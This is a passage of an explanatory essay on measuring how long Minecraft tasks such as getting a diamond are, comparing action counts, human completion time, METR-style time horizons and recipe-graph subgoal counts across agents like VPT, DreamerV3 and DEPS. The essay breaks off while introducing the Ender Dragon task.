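# How to measure the horizon of Minecraft tasks: action counts, subgoals and planning depth

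## The diamond task and the dispute over its length

Minecraft is a video game set in a world of blocks, which the player can break, collect and put down again. Each new game generates a new landscape, and there is no set goal. Since 2019, AI researchers have tested their systems on getting a diamond, starting with nothing. This is a standard example of a *long-horizon* task, meaning one that takes a long stretch of behaviour to complete. Success looks like evidence that an AI system can pursue a goal over such a stretch, but how good that evidence is depends on how one measures the task's length. A skilled person needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions if every twentieth of a second counts as one, but has to obtain only about a dozen different items.

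### From an empty inventory to a diamond

The player starts at a random place in an unfamiliar world with an empty inventory (the store of items the player carries). Diamonds lie deep underground and are rare; iron ore is about 20 times as common. The player can't dig for diamonds right away because most materials require a particular tool. Wood can be gathered by hand, but stone requires a wooden pickaxe, iron ore a stone pickaxe, and diamonds an iron pickaxe. The player therefore has to alternate between gathering materials and crafting the next tool, which means combining items according to fixed recipes.

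The *agent* is the AI system that plays the game. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into its next action. In the standard set-up, the agent sends a command 20 times a second, and each of these ticks is one *environment step*, or one action. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts in a new world and ends with success, death or the time limit. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives when something happens that its designers want. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The agent plays many episodes, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely.

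In each episode of the diamond task, an agent earns a reward the first time it obtains each of twelve milestone items on the path to a diamond. The last column of the table lists the rewards from MineRL, the competition where the task began.

| | Milestone | How the player gets it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log | Hit a tree until a block of wood breaks | 1 |
| 2 | Plank | Craft from logs | 2 |
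| 3 | Stick | Craft from planks | 4 |
| 4 | Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 |
| 5 | Wooden pickaxe | Craft at the table from planks and sticks | 8 |
| 6 | Cobblestone | Mine stone with the wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| 7 | Stone pickaxe | Craft at the table from cobblestone and sticks | 32 |
| 8 | Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | 64 |
| 9 | Furnace | Craft at the table from cobblestone | 32 |
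| 10 | Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace | 128 |
| 11 | Iron pickaxe | Craft at the table from ingots and sticks | 256 |
| 12 | Diamond | Mine with the iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

The order can vary slightly. A furnace needs no iron, so a player can build it before or after finding the ore, and published lists of the milestones place it differently. The player also needs more than one of some items, because some recipes use up several pieces of the same material. Under the original rules, an episode ends when the agent obtains the diamond, dies or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes of play. Later experiments set their own limits.

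### How the task came to stand for long horizons

MineRL, a series of contests at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, posed the diamond task in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) named "sparse rewards and long time horizons" as the two crucial challenges in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, the proposal for the first contest. Sparse rewards means that nearly all of an agent's actions bring no reward, so it gets little guidance on which of them were useful. The proposal also described the task as one "requiring long-term planning". A long time horizon is a property of the task, while planning is something an agent may or may not do to complete it, and much of the later confusion comes from conflating the two.

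The organisers were more interested in algorithms that learn from little experience, with the help of recorded human play, than in the task's length. They supplied over 60 million recorded pairs of game state and human action, and limited each entry to 8 million training steps, roughly 110 hours of play. More than 1,000 people registered, but no agent obtained a diamond. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best team reached the iron pickaxe, one item short of the diamond, and had an average score of 61.61, compared with 1,571 for an agent that collected everything. The organisers kept the task for the following year, and *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021) gives the missing diamond as a reason.

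The 2021 contest makes it doubtful that the failure of 2019 is a measure of how long the task is. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) report in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the organisers opened a second track that allowed any method, including hand-written rules, and that entries in this track found the first diamonds of the series. The winning agent found 21 in 100 episodes. It learned by reinforcement learning, but it trained on about 2.5 billion frames of play, some 300 times the number allowed in the restricted track, and chose from 20 actions that its designers had picked as useful. The second-place team wrote the agent's behaviour by hand for every stage except chopping trees, and its agent got a diamond in 10% of its runs.

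The hand-written agent complicates the claim that the task requires long-term planning. Its programmers did the planning before the episode began, and the agent then followed their instructions. It took as many steps as an agent that had worked out the path for itself would have needed.

### Agents that reached the diamond

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) recorded nearly 2,000 hours of gameplay by paid players, along with their keystrokes and mouse movements. They trained a network on these recordings to infer a player's actions from video alone, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet. They trained a policy to imitate the players in the labelled videos and fine-tuned it on footage of the opening minutes of a game. Finally, they trained it further with reinforcement learning, giving a reward for each item on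 the way to a diamond pickaxe, which players can make only after collecting diamonds. The agent used the same mouse-and-keyboard interface as a person and had to drag items around in menus. It collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5%.

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without data from human play. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025. They trained a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen, and what reward will follow, if the agent takes certain actions. The policy learns from sequences that this model generates, while the agent keeps collecting real experience to correct the model. Each of the twelve milestones earned a reward of 1. Every agent the team trained, each on a single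 graphics processor, found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training contained one. The interface was easier than VPT's. Crafting took a single command, and the team used an altered setting for breaking blocks because an agent that picks its actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long.

Other agents instead use a language model to choose their actions. The best-known early one is Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023. A general-purpose language model, which already contains much written knowledge about the game, decides what to do, and a layer of ready-made scripts named MineFlayer carries out the decisions. Hafner and colleagues grant that Voyager obtains items about as far along the path as DreamerV3 does, but object that people engineered MineFlayer specifically for Minecraft and that it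 offers the agent high-level actions. One such action can stand for many key presses, so the language model chooses far fewer actions than there are ticks in the game.

### Two counts of one task

The estimate of 24,000 actions comes from VPT and equals 20 minutes of play at 20 actions a second. It is a lower bound on what a typical proficient player needs to get a diamond pickaxe, rather than just a diamond. OpenAI put the figure in the opening paragraph of its announcement, where it also called the work "a step towards general computer-using agents". Hafner and colleagues instead describe the diamond task as the discovery of "a sequence of 12 items". On these figures, each item takes an average of 2,000 actions.

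Both counts are correct, but each omits something the other captures. Baker and colleagues point out that an agent already standing in front of a tree must send the attack command 60 times in a row to get the first log. The first count treats this as 60 actions, while a person would call it holding down a button and remember one decision at most. Crafting also involves little decision-making when the interface is simple. Kanervisto and colleagues remark that a single if-then statement can handle it in MineRL, since the agent only has to pick the right command once it has the ingredients. Eight of the twelve milestones come from crafting or smelting.

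Still, the small count makes the task look easier than it is, because an agent that knows the twelve items still has most of the work to do. Although the recipe is the same in every world, the terrain varies, so no fixed list of key presses will reliably lead to a diamond. The agent has to find trees, stone, iron and finally diamonds while dealing with darkness, lava and hostile creatures. It can drop or destroy an item that it needs, and death ends the attempt.

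The dispute is over whether completing a task of many thousands of actions shows that an agent plans and pursues goals over long horizons. The number of actions reveals very little about how the agent came to complete the task. An agent that held down the forward key for 20 minutes would also produce 24,000 actions, while chess players think ahead in games that often last only 40 moves a side.

None of this shows that the conclusion is false of VPT, DreamerV3 or Voyager. It does mean that the conclusion needs evidence of its own, and somebody who has to judge such a claim can go and look for it with these questions:

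1. What counts as one action, how many did the agent itself take, and how long would a skilled person need for the same work?
2. How many subgoals (intermediate results that a plan names as its next target) does the task contain, and at how many points was there a real choice between them?
3. Who chose the subgoals: the agent, the people who set the rewards or wrote the rules, the players whom it imitated, or a language model?
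4. How much time passes between an action and the reward that it helps to bring about?
5. How hard is the task to learn, given that a long task can be easy and a short one nearly impossible?
6. At which stage do the failed attempts fail?
7. How far back does the agent's memory reach, and how many future decisions does it take into account when it makes the present one?
8. Which of these measures fits the claim that somebody is actually making?

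## Counting actions and converting them into human time

The figure of 24,000 actions comes from converting 20 minutes of play at 20 actions per second. To interpret it, we need to know whose play took 20 minutes and why the conversion uses 20 actions per second rather than 2 or 60.

### Whose 20 minutes they are

Baker and colleagues asked paid players to start in a new world and make a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes. Fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so the median completion time is more than 20 minutes, but the recordings can't show how much more. The best-known figure for the length of the task is therefore the 20-minute limit converted to ticks, rather than a measured completion time.

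The figure of 24,000 actions also describes how long people take. VPT's episodes during reinforcement learning lasted 10 minutes, or 12,000 ticks, so each pickaxe it made took at most half that many actions. The agent was faster than most people when it succeeded, but it made a pickaxe in only 2.5% of episodes, probably those where iron and diamonds happened to be close by. Baker and colleagues give a comparison figure of 12% for people.

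DreamerV3's episodes ran for up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, twice the limit in the original contests. Hafner and colleagues write that experienced players need about 20 minutes to obtain diamonds, citing VPT, but VPT's figure is for making a diamond pickaxe. The 36,000-step limit is only an upper bound on how long a success took, since an agent succeeds whether it finds a diamond at step 15,000 or step 35,000.

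The numbers 12,000, 18,000, 24,000 and 36,000 in papers on the diamond task are all chosen time limits.

### What fills the ticks

In VPT's interface, one action specifies which of 20 keys and mouse buttons are down and how far the mouse moves in a twentieth of a second. The most common is the null action, with no button pressed and no mouse movement. Baker and colleagues found that it makes up 35% of all the actions people take. The player may be waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between two movements or, in the paper's example, fetching a glass of water. If the share is the same in attempts at the diamond pickaxe, about 8,400 of the 24,000 actions are null.

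This caused trouble in training. Early versions of the imitating policy did nothing far more often than people do, frequently in over 95% of ticks, so the team had to remove null actions from the training data.

During many of the remaining ticks, the player is holding down a button. Each log takes 60 attack actions, so the five logs needed to make a diamond pickaxe and the tools before it take 300 actions and perhaps five decisions. Players also hold down the attack button to mine cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds. The longest stretch is the final search, for a diamond. After making the iron pickaxe, people often take more than 10,000 actions to find one, which is over eight minutes and more than 40% of the 24,000 actions.

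The count can also understate what a player does, because a player can run, jump, turn and attack in the same tick. VPT's policy chooses one of 8,641 button combinations, which include whether to move the mouse, and if it moves the mouse, it also chooses one of 121 movements. A chess player, by comparison, has a few dozen legal moves at a time. The number of actions doesn't show how many alternatives were available at each step, or how many of them would have made any difference.

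### The same play through other interfaces

Agent designers often use *action repeat*, in which the agent chooses a command and the software holds it for several ticks before the agent chooses again. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) let their diamond-seeking agents choose once every eight frames, so twenty minutes of play takes 3,000 choices. The setting is largely a matter of convention. Using the same algorithm throughout, Hafner and colleagues use no action repeat in Minecraft, but hold each command for four steps in Atari games and for two in a set of simulated robot tasks.

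The unmodified game updates its world 20 times a second but typically draws the screen 60 to 100 times a second. Baker and colleagues slowed the drawing to match the updates. A policy that chose an action for every frame at 60 frames a second would have to make 72,000 choices in the same 20 minutes.

| When the agent chooses | Choices in 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| At every picture, 60 times a second | 72,000 |
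| At every tick, as VPT and DreamerV3 do | 24,000 |
| At every eighth tick, as in the experiments of Kanervisto and colleagues | 3,000 |
| Once a minute, by calling a script (an invented rate, for illustration) | 20 |

Crafting commands shorten the list further. In the interface of *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), a craft or smelt command succeeds automatically if the agent holds the ingredients. Crafting and smelting account for eight of the twelve milestones, so this removes a good deal of careful mouse work, but none of the walking or digging. A single call to one of Voyager's scripts can cover walking and digging too. These calls vary in length, so the last row of the table is only a guess at the resulting count.

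These differences affect results as well as action counts. Kanervisto, Scheller and their co-authors trained agents by *deep Q-learning*, in which a network learns to estimate how much reward will follow each available action. Their basic agent averaged 3.8 points on MineRL's scale, where a log and a plank together are worth 3. Extra rewards and a separate learner for each item brought the average to 4.5. The team then replaced the learned crafting with fixed sequences of commands, which left the agent less to do for itself, and the average rose to 33.5. The best single episode went from 99 points to 547, the total for everything up to and including the iron pickaxe. The time limit was 15 minutes throughout.

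DreamerV3 sits between these cases. It chooses at every tick, like VPT, but Hafner and colleagues adapted the environment in several ways, partly after having people test it by hand:

- Breaking blocks. The altered setting comes from earlier work, and the arithmetic bears out the team's reason for using it. DreamerV3 spreads 1% of its probability evenly over all actions, so even a policy that was certain it should attack would let go at some point during 60 ticks in more than 40% of attempts.
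- Jumping. A jump needs the key to stay down for longer than one tick. The software therefore keeps it pressed for 200 milliseconds, or four ticks, after a single jump command.
- Crafting. One abstract command replaces the menus.
- Ending the episode. The original environment stopped when the agent broke the diamond ore, sometimes before it had picked up the diamond, so some successful episodes went without their reward. The new version lets the agent carry on.

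These fixes are sensible, and the paper discloses them, but they mean that 1,000 DreamerV3 actions and 1,000 VPT actions are different amounts of work, even though both take 50 seconds.

### Slicing time more finely

Researchers still use the action count to explain why the task is long. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a later paper on finding diamonds, calls it a long-horizon task that takes "thousands of low-level actions". But the count also depends on how often an agent can send commands. Suppose an agent can send 60 commands a second instead of 20, and plays exactly as before by sending each command three times. Its action count triples, though it chops the same trees, digs the same tunnels and looks no further ahead. A measure of planning should be the same in both cases, so the action count alone is not a good one.

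Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give the distinction behind this test its proper terms. *Physical time*, t, is the time that passes in the environment. *Algorithmic time*, k, is the number of steps the agent takes. If each step lasts δt, then

t = k × δt.

At 20 steps a second, each step lasts δt = 0.05 seconds, and 1,200 seconds of play takes 24,000 steps. At 60 steps a second, δt is a third as long, and the same period takes 72,000 steps. The designer's choice of step length therefore changes the number of steps, k, without changing the duration.

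The test works only if the agent can play the same way at both rates. An agent that chose one key press a minute could hardly steer around lava, so a very low command rate changes the task. An agent can play the same way at 20 and 60 commands a second, so a change in the task can't explain a failed test between those rates.

Somebody who wants to defend the count can answer that fine control makes a task harder, and that a number that rises with difficulty is measuring something. This is right, and Tallec and colleagues explain why. They compare two quantities. V(s) is the reward an agent can expect from situation s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a for one step and then follows its policy. Deep Q-learning picks actions by comparing their Q values. But an action that lasts a twentieth of a second does little harm even when it is wrong,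 because the agent can correct it on the next tick. As the steps get shorter, the difference between Q and V shrinks in proportion:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt).

The last term is at most a constant times δt. Suppose looking away from a tree for a full second reduces the reward by 20 units. Looking away for one tick then reduces it by about 1 unit at 20 ticks a second, and by a third of a unit at 60. If a network's estimates are off by 2 units, they are accurate enough to distinguish good one-second actions from bad ones, but not good one-tick actions from bad ones. In the experiments, deep Q-learning and a related method for continuous controls did collapse when the steps became small.

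Part of this difficulty comes from the learning method. Tallec and colleagues trained their network to learn the difference between Q and V, divided by δt, which does not vanish as the steps get shorter. They also adjusted exploration and learning rates to match. Their algorithm performed similarly over a wide range of step lengths, so dividing the same task into many more actions need not make it much harder for an algorithm designed to handle short steps. It is uncertain how far this applies to Minecraft, because the proofs assume an environment that changes smoothly, which crafting does not, and the study does not cover the family of algorithms that VPT uses for reinforcement learning.

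Evidence from Minecraft favours counting actions. When Baker and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning from a random policy, using the ordinary mouse and keyboard, it never learned to collect logs reliably. They estimated that random play has a one in 2^60 chance of felling a log the agent is already facing. Earlier projects had used lower frame rates and ready-made commands for crafting and attacking, which made useful behaviour much easier to find by chance.

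This is also why some recent work deliberately keeps the hard interface. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) has an agent press keys and move a mouse 20 times a second. *GROW* (2026) rejects higher-level commands so that the agent has to learn how to combine key presses into longer strategies. A count of 24,000 actions, reported with a description of the interface, is therefore decent evidence that an agent can carry out a long stretch of fine control without people bundling the key presses for it. This is an achievement in learning and execution, which an agent could manage by reacting well to whatever is on the screen.

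### How long people take over each item

A stopwatch runs at the same speed whatever the control rate, so the time a skilled person needs, the task's *human-time length*, passes the test that the action count fails. Baker and colleagues recorded these medians:

| Item | Median time | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | 970 |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | 1,390 |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | 2,790 |
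| Diamond pickaxe | Over 20 minutes | Over 24,000 |

The last column adds nothing to the one before it. Apart from rounding, it is the time in seconds multiplied by 20.

The work is spread unevenly across the milestones. Players pass the first seven of the twelve, up to the stone pickaxe, in little more than two minutes. The remaining five and the diamond pickaxe itself take at least 17 more. Subtracting one median from another is rough, since each may come from different players, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. The average of 2,000 actions per item therefore describes hardly any of the items, since most are much quicker to get and the diamond is much slower.

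Human time is also a flawed measure because it depends on the players' skill. Baker and colleagues call their players proficient, but they hired them through a freelancing website, with an advertisement that said prior Minecraft experience was not necessary, and picked the first ten at random from the applicants. The players had probably had plenty of practice by the time they were asked to make diamond pickaxes later in the project. Still, enthusiasts would have taken less time on the same task, and beginners more.

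### METR's time horizon

The best-known use of human time is a measure from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the *50% time horizon*: the human-time length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at a value. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each AI agent six times on every task. Then it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t. In a simple form, the curve is

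p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A horizon in this sense describes an AI system, and researchers estimate it from the system's results on many tasks. The 20 minutes in Minecraft is the length of a single task. It would be the horizon of VPT or DreamerV3 only if the agent succeeded about half the time at tasks of that length, and neither comes close to that rate on the full task.

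A horizon is also not the length of time a system works. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, while a person would build it in stages. Minecraft runs at the same speed for both, so smelting and falling take an agent as long as they take a person, and the agent can save time only by playing better.

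In the 2025 paper, the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show the upper limit of its ability. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

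The tasks have changed too. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger collection of tasks, and the results were mostly within the earlier margins of error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a further round of evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, this round adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

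A 20-minute game may still be long for a model with a 12-hour or 16-hour horizon, because those figures come mostly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons on economically valuable work in general to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its report *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth but different absolute values in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. A model with a horizon of many hours in programming may have one of a few minutes, or of several days, in another field.

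Even within METR's collection, tasks of similar length vary a great deal in how hard they are for an AI agent. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR puts the agent's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is an average over tasks ranging from those it always completed to those it always failed.

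Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the results are evidence of almost nothing about whether AI systems will soon replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Software scores every solution, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Whether or not his conclusion is right, the list is useful for comparing METR's tasks with Minecraft. Software can also score the diamond task, by checking the inventory, but mistakes in the game can have serious consequences. A player who falls into lava in the eighteenth minute can lose the iron pickaxe and everything else.

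### Digging and debugging

Twenty minutes of digging and 20 minutes of software work take a person the same amount of time, but they may have nothing else in common. METR makes a related point when it explains what it counts as one task. It treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. It treats searching an enormous text for a few hidden facts the same way. Many people could split either job without ever speaking to each other. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

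The diamond task is a mixture of the two. Players can't divide up the toolmaking, because they need a stone pickaxe before they can mine iron ore. The search for the diamond is closer to the search for hidden facts in the text. Ten players with ten iron pickaxes could dig ten tunnels, and the first to hit a diamond would finish the job for all of them. For one player, this search often takes more than eight minutes, and a longer search mostly means more digging. The player does have to pick a depth and a direction and notice lava in time, and Baker and colleagues saw their agent develop efficient digging patterns and explore caves. But an unlucky player may dig for an extra five minutes without facing any new kind of decision.

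In software work, too, a programmer may spend several minutes waiting for a test to finish. Human time includes all of this waiting, just as the action count includes null actions. Human time also tracks difficulty unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the tasks became hardly any harder for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so it increased much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30.

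The stretch of Minecraft from stone tools to the 20-minute mark falls inside that flat range, but VPT's success rate fell sharply there, from over 80% of episodes for an iron pickaxe to 2.5% for a diamond pickaxe. This contrast means that a curve for software can't be used to estimate the difficulty of the diamond task, and that success on 20-minute tasks in one domain isn't evidence of success on 20-minute tasks in the other. It doesn't prove that the game is harder than programming, because VPT is a very different system from the language models in Fithian's data.

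## Counting subgoals and real choices

To see how a task is put together, one can list what the player has to obtain, what each item depends on, and where the player has to make a decision. Counting actions or minutes doesn't capture this structure. Minecraft suits this kind of analysis because its recipes never change.

### Working backward from a diamond pickaxe

A *recipe graph* has a node for each item and arrows leading to it from everything the player needs to get it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, built one with two kinds of arrow for an agent named Plan4MC. Making a stone pickaxe *consumes* three cobblestone and two sticks, and *requires* a nearby crafting table, which is not used up. Each arrow has a quantity, and the arrows never form a loop.

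To get a plan from the graph, start at the target and look up what it consumes and requires. Subtract whatever the player already has, then do the same for each missing item, until the only things left are those a player can gather by hand. For the diamond pickaxe, the target in the VPT experiments, this gives:

1. The diamond pickaxe consumes 3 diamonds and 2 sticks.
2. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which consumes 3 iron ingots and 2 sticks.
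3. The ingots consume 3 iron ore and some fuel, and require a furnace. In Plan4MC's graph, smelting one item burns one plank.
4. The furnace consumes 8 cobblestone. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, which consumes 3 cobblestone and 2 sticks.
5. Mining cobblestone requires a wooden pickaxe, which consumes 3 planks and 2 sticks.
6. The pickaxes and the furnace all require a crafting table, which consumes 4 planks.
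7. Two planks make 4 sticks, and one log makes 4 planks.

Adding up the quantities gives the shopping list:

| Material | Total | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3 | Diamond pickaxe |
| Iron ore | 3 | Three ingots for the iron pickaxe |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 8 for the furnace, 3 for the stone pickaxe |
| Stick | 8 | 2 for each of the four pickaxes |
| Plank | 14 | 4 for the crafting table, 3 for the wooden pickaxe, 4 for sticks, 3 for fuel |
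| Log | 4 | 14 planks at 4 to a log, rounded up |

Baker and colleagues estimate 11 cobblestone, 3 iron ore and 5 logs. The first two figures match the recipes, but the recipes require only four logs. The fifth log may be for a second crafting table. A player who leaves the first table at the surface and builds another underground needs 18 planks, which takes five logs.

A player who only wants a diamond needs two fewer diamonds than one who wants a diamond pickaxe, but otherwise the same materials. Sticks come in batches of four, so making the first three pickaxes takes two batches and leaves the two sticks required for the diamond pickaxe.

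### Items, depth and order

Three numbers summarise the graph. The simplest is the number of distinct items, which is 13 for the diamond pickaxe and 12 for a diamond.

The *dependency depth* is the number of items in the longest chain in which each item needs the one before. For the diamond pickaxe, the chain is log, plank, stick, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, iron ore, iron ingot, iron pickaxe, diamond and diamond pickaxe. That is 11 items, or 10 if the player stops at the diamond. Only the crafting table and the furnace are off the chain. Depth measures how much of the work a team couldn't do in parallel. The diamond task has 10 of its 12 items on the chain, so it is almost entirely sequential.

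The third number is the count of *choice points*, moments when more than one subgoal is possible and the choice affects success. As far as the recipes go, the diamond task has almost none. A player with planks can make either sticks or the crafting table first. The furnace can come before the stone pickaxe, between the stone pickaxe and the iron ore, or after the ore. The 12 items therefore have 2 × 3 = 6 possible orders, compared with 12!, or about 479 million, if there were no dependencies. The choice between sticks and a crafting table also doesn't affect success, since the player needs both within seconds.

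This is why a chain of 12 items is so much easier to plan than 12 moves in a typical board game. If a planner has b options at each of d steps, it faces

b × b × ... × b = b^d

possible sequences. With 30 options a move, roughly as in chess, 12 moves give 30^12, or about 5 × 10^17 sequences, and a mistake on the third move may not show until the tenth. With one option at each step, there is one sequence, however many steps it has.

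Topological sorting is a routine operation that orders items so that each comes after the ones it depends on. *Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses it to tell a language model which materials a task needs before the model writes a plan. Plan4MC uses no language model during play. Its search follows one missing ingredient down to the raw materials, then moves on to the next, and never has to compare two plans.

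Yuan and colleagues compared this search with plans written by ChatGPT, using the same trained skills for both. On ten tasks involving iron, the search succeeded in 26.7% of attempts and ChatGPT in 3.0%. ChatGPT had most of the necessary knowledge, since it had also written the entries for the graph, with only 6 mistakes in 55, which the team corrected. It had more trouble keeping track of a long plan. A language model of 2023 could therefore fail on a long chain of subgoals that a few lines of conventional code could handle without comparing alternatives. Completing the chain is weak evidence that an agent can choose well between plans.

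All this assumes that the agent knows the recipes. An agent that has to discover by trial and error that collecting stone requires a pickaxe has a much harder problem, but it is a problem of learning rather than planning.

### One path, many counts

Published subgoal counts for the diamond task differ because researchers divide the path differently. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), which presents the language-model agent DEPS, gives at least 13 subgoals in its introduction but lists 12 required skills in its appendix. The appendix counts kinds of goal, so mining three logs is one skill. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the same task on 10 milestones, leaving out planks and sticks.

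| Source | Target | What is in the count | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL | Diamond | Items | 12 |
| Su and colleagues | Diamond | Items, without planks and sticks | 10 |
| Wang and colleagues, introduction | Diamond | Subgoals | At least 13 |
| Wang and colleagues, appendix | Diamond | Kinds of goal | 12 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Iron pickaxe | Kinds of skill | 16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Iron pickaxe | Every use of a skill | 117 |

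The last two rows describe the same plan, which starts with bare hands and ends one item short of the diamond. It has 16 kinds of skill rather than 11 because finding a resource and placing a crafting table count as separate skills. It has 117 steps because the agent repeats many of these skills. Counted this way, even getting a piece of cobblestone, the sixth item on MineRL's list, takes more than ten subgoals.

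Counting repeated steps can reveal differences in difficulty that a count of distinct skills misses. In Plan4MC, shears, a bucket and an iron trapdoor each involve 13 kinds of skill, but they take two, three and four iron ingots. Their plans have 61, 91 and 121 steps, or about 30 more for each extra ingot. Plan4MC made the shears in 43% of attempts, the bucket in 20% and the trapdoor in 13%, though these percentages are rough because there were only 30 attempts at each.

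A subgoal count therefore means little unless the reader also knows the target, what counts as a subgoal and how repeats are counted. A "12-subgoal task" and a "117-step task" may be nearly the same task described in two ways.

### What the recipes leave out

The recipe graph omits searching and surviving, so subgoal counts understate the work. Iron ore, for example, is one node whether the nearest vein is ten blocks away or two hundred.

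Wang and colleagues measured how often DEPS's *controller*, the trained network that carries out each subgoal, succeeded at obtaining individual items. Crafting at a table succeeded 90% of the time. Within 3,000 steps, the controller mined one iron ore 40% of the time and three only 16% of the time, although both tasks are the same node in the graph. With an iron pickaxe in hand, it mined a diamond within 12,000 steps 35% of the time. Tools also wear out, and the team writes that one iron pickaxe is typically not enough because diamonds are so rare. A second pickaxe requires more ore, fuel and sticks but doesn't increase the number of distinct items.

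The team also ran DEPS in a text-only version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes and mining rules but removes the landscape. DEPS obtained the diamond in 50% of attempts there and in 0.59% in the game itself, where the controller had to walk and dig. Even 50% is poor for naming a dozen items in the right order, so the recipes did give the language models of the time some trouble. But the further drop of 49 percentage points came from the walking and digging, which subgoal counts leave out.

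People have the same difficulty. In Li and colleagues' figures for human players, everyone completed the tasks that need only wood or stone, but success fell to 86% for iron tasks and 17% for the diamond group. Forgetting how to make an iron pickaxe is unlikely to explain so many failures in the diamond group.

The landscape also creates choices that the recipes don't show. Suppose a player makes a stone pickaxe at the surface, leaves the crafting table there and heads underground with nothing else. The player will find iron ore and plenty of cobblestone for a furnace. But the iron pickaxe also requires a new crafting table (4 planks), a batch of sticks (2 planks) and fuel (3 planks), for a total of nine planks, or three logs. There are no trees underground. Finding coal would save the fuel planks, but the other six would still take two logs.

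So the decision to go down the mine is a real choice. A player with three spare logs and a player with none have passed the same seven milestones, but only the first is ready for the next five. The second may not notice the shortage until several minutes later, with iron ore in hand and a long climb back to the surface. Gathering far too much wood is also a mistake because it can use up the time limit, as Wang and colleagues point out. An agent may bring the right amount out of foresight or learned habit, and only separate tests of foresight can distinguish the two.

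Other choices depend on what is nearby. To get a bed, a player can kill sheep for wool, take a bed from a village, or kill spiders and make wool from their string. The best way depends on whether a sheep or a village is within reach. Measured by such choices, the bed involves more planning than the diamond, although it takes only five kinds of skill in DEPS's task list, compared with 12 for the diamond.

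To choose between available subgoals, DEPS uses a network that estimates how many steps each would take and picks the quickest. On 13 tasks that need iron, this raised the average success rate from 4.6% to 12.6%, so choosing between subgoals clearly matters in some Minecraft tasks. For the diamond, the rate went from 0.50% to 0.59%, a difference well within the reported spread, but success was so rare that the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit.

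### The Ender Dragon and the log cabin

Some Minecraft tasks offer more choice. Su and colleagues also tested agents on killing the Ender Dragon, the closest thing the game has to a final boss. Their list for this task contains the 10 diamond milestones and 14 more. The player makes a diamond pickaxe and sword, mines obsidian and uses it to build a portal to a second world called the Nether. The player also kills creatures called blazes and endermen to get the ingredients for Eyes of Ender, which open the way to the dragon.

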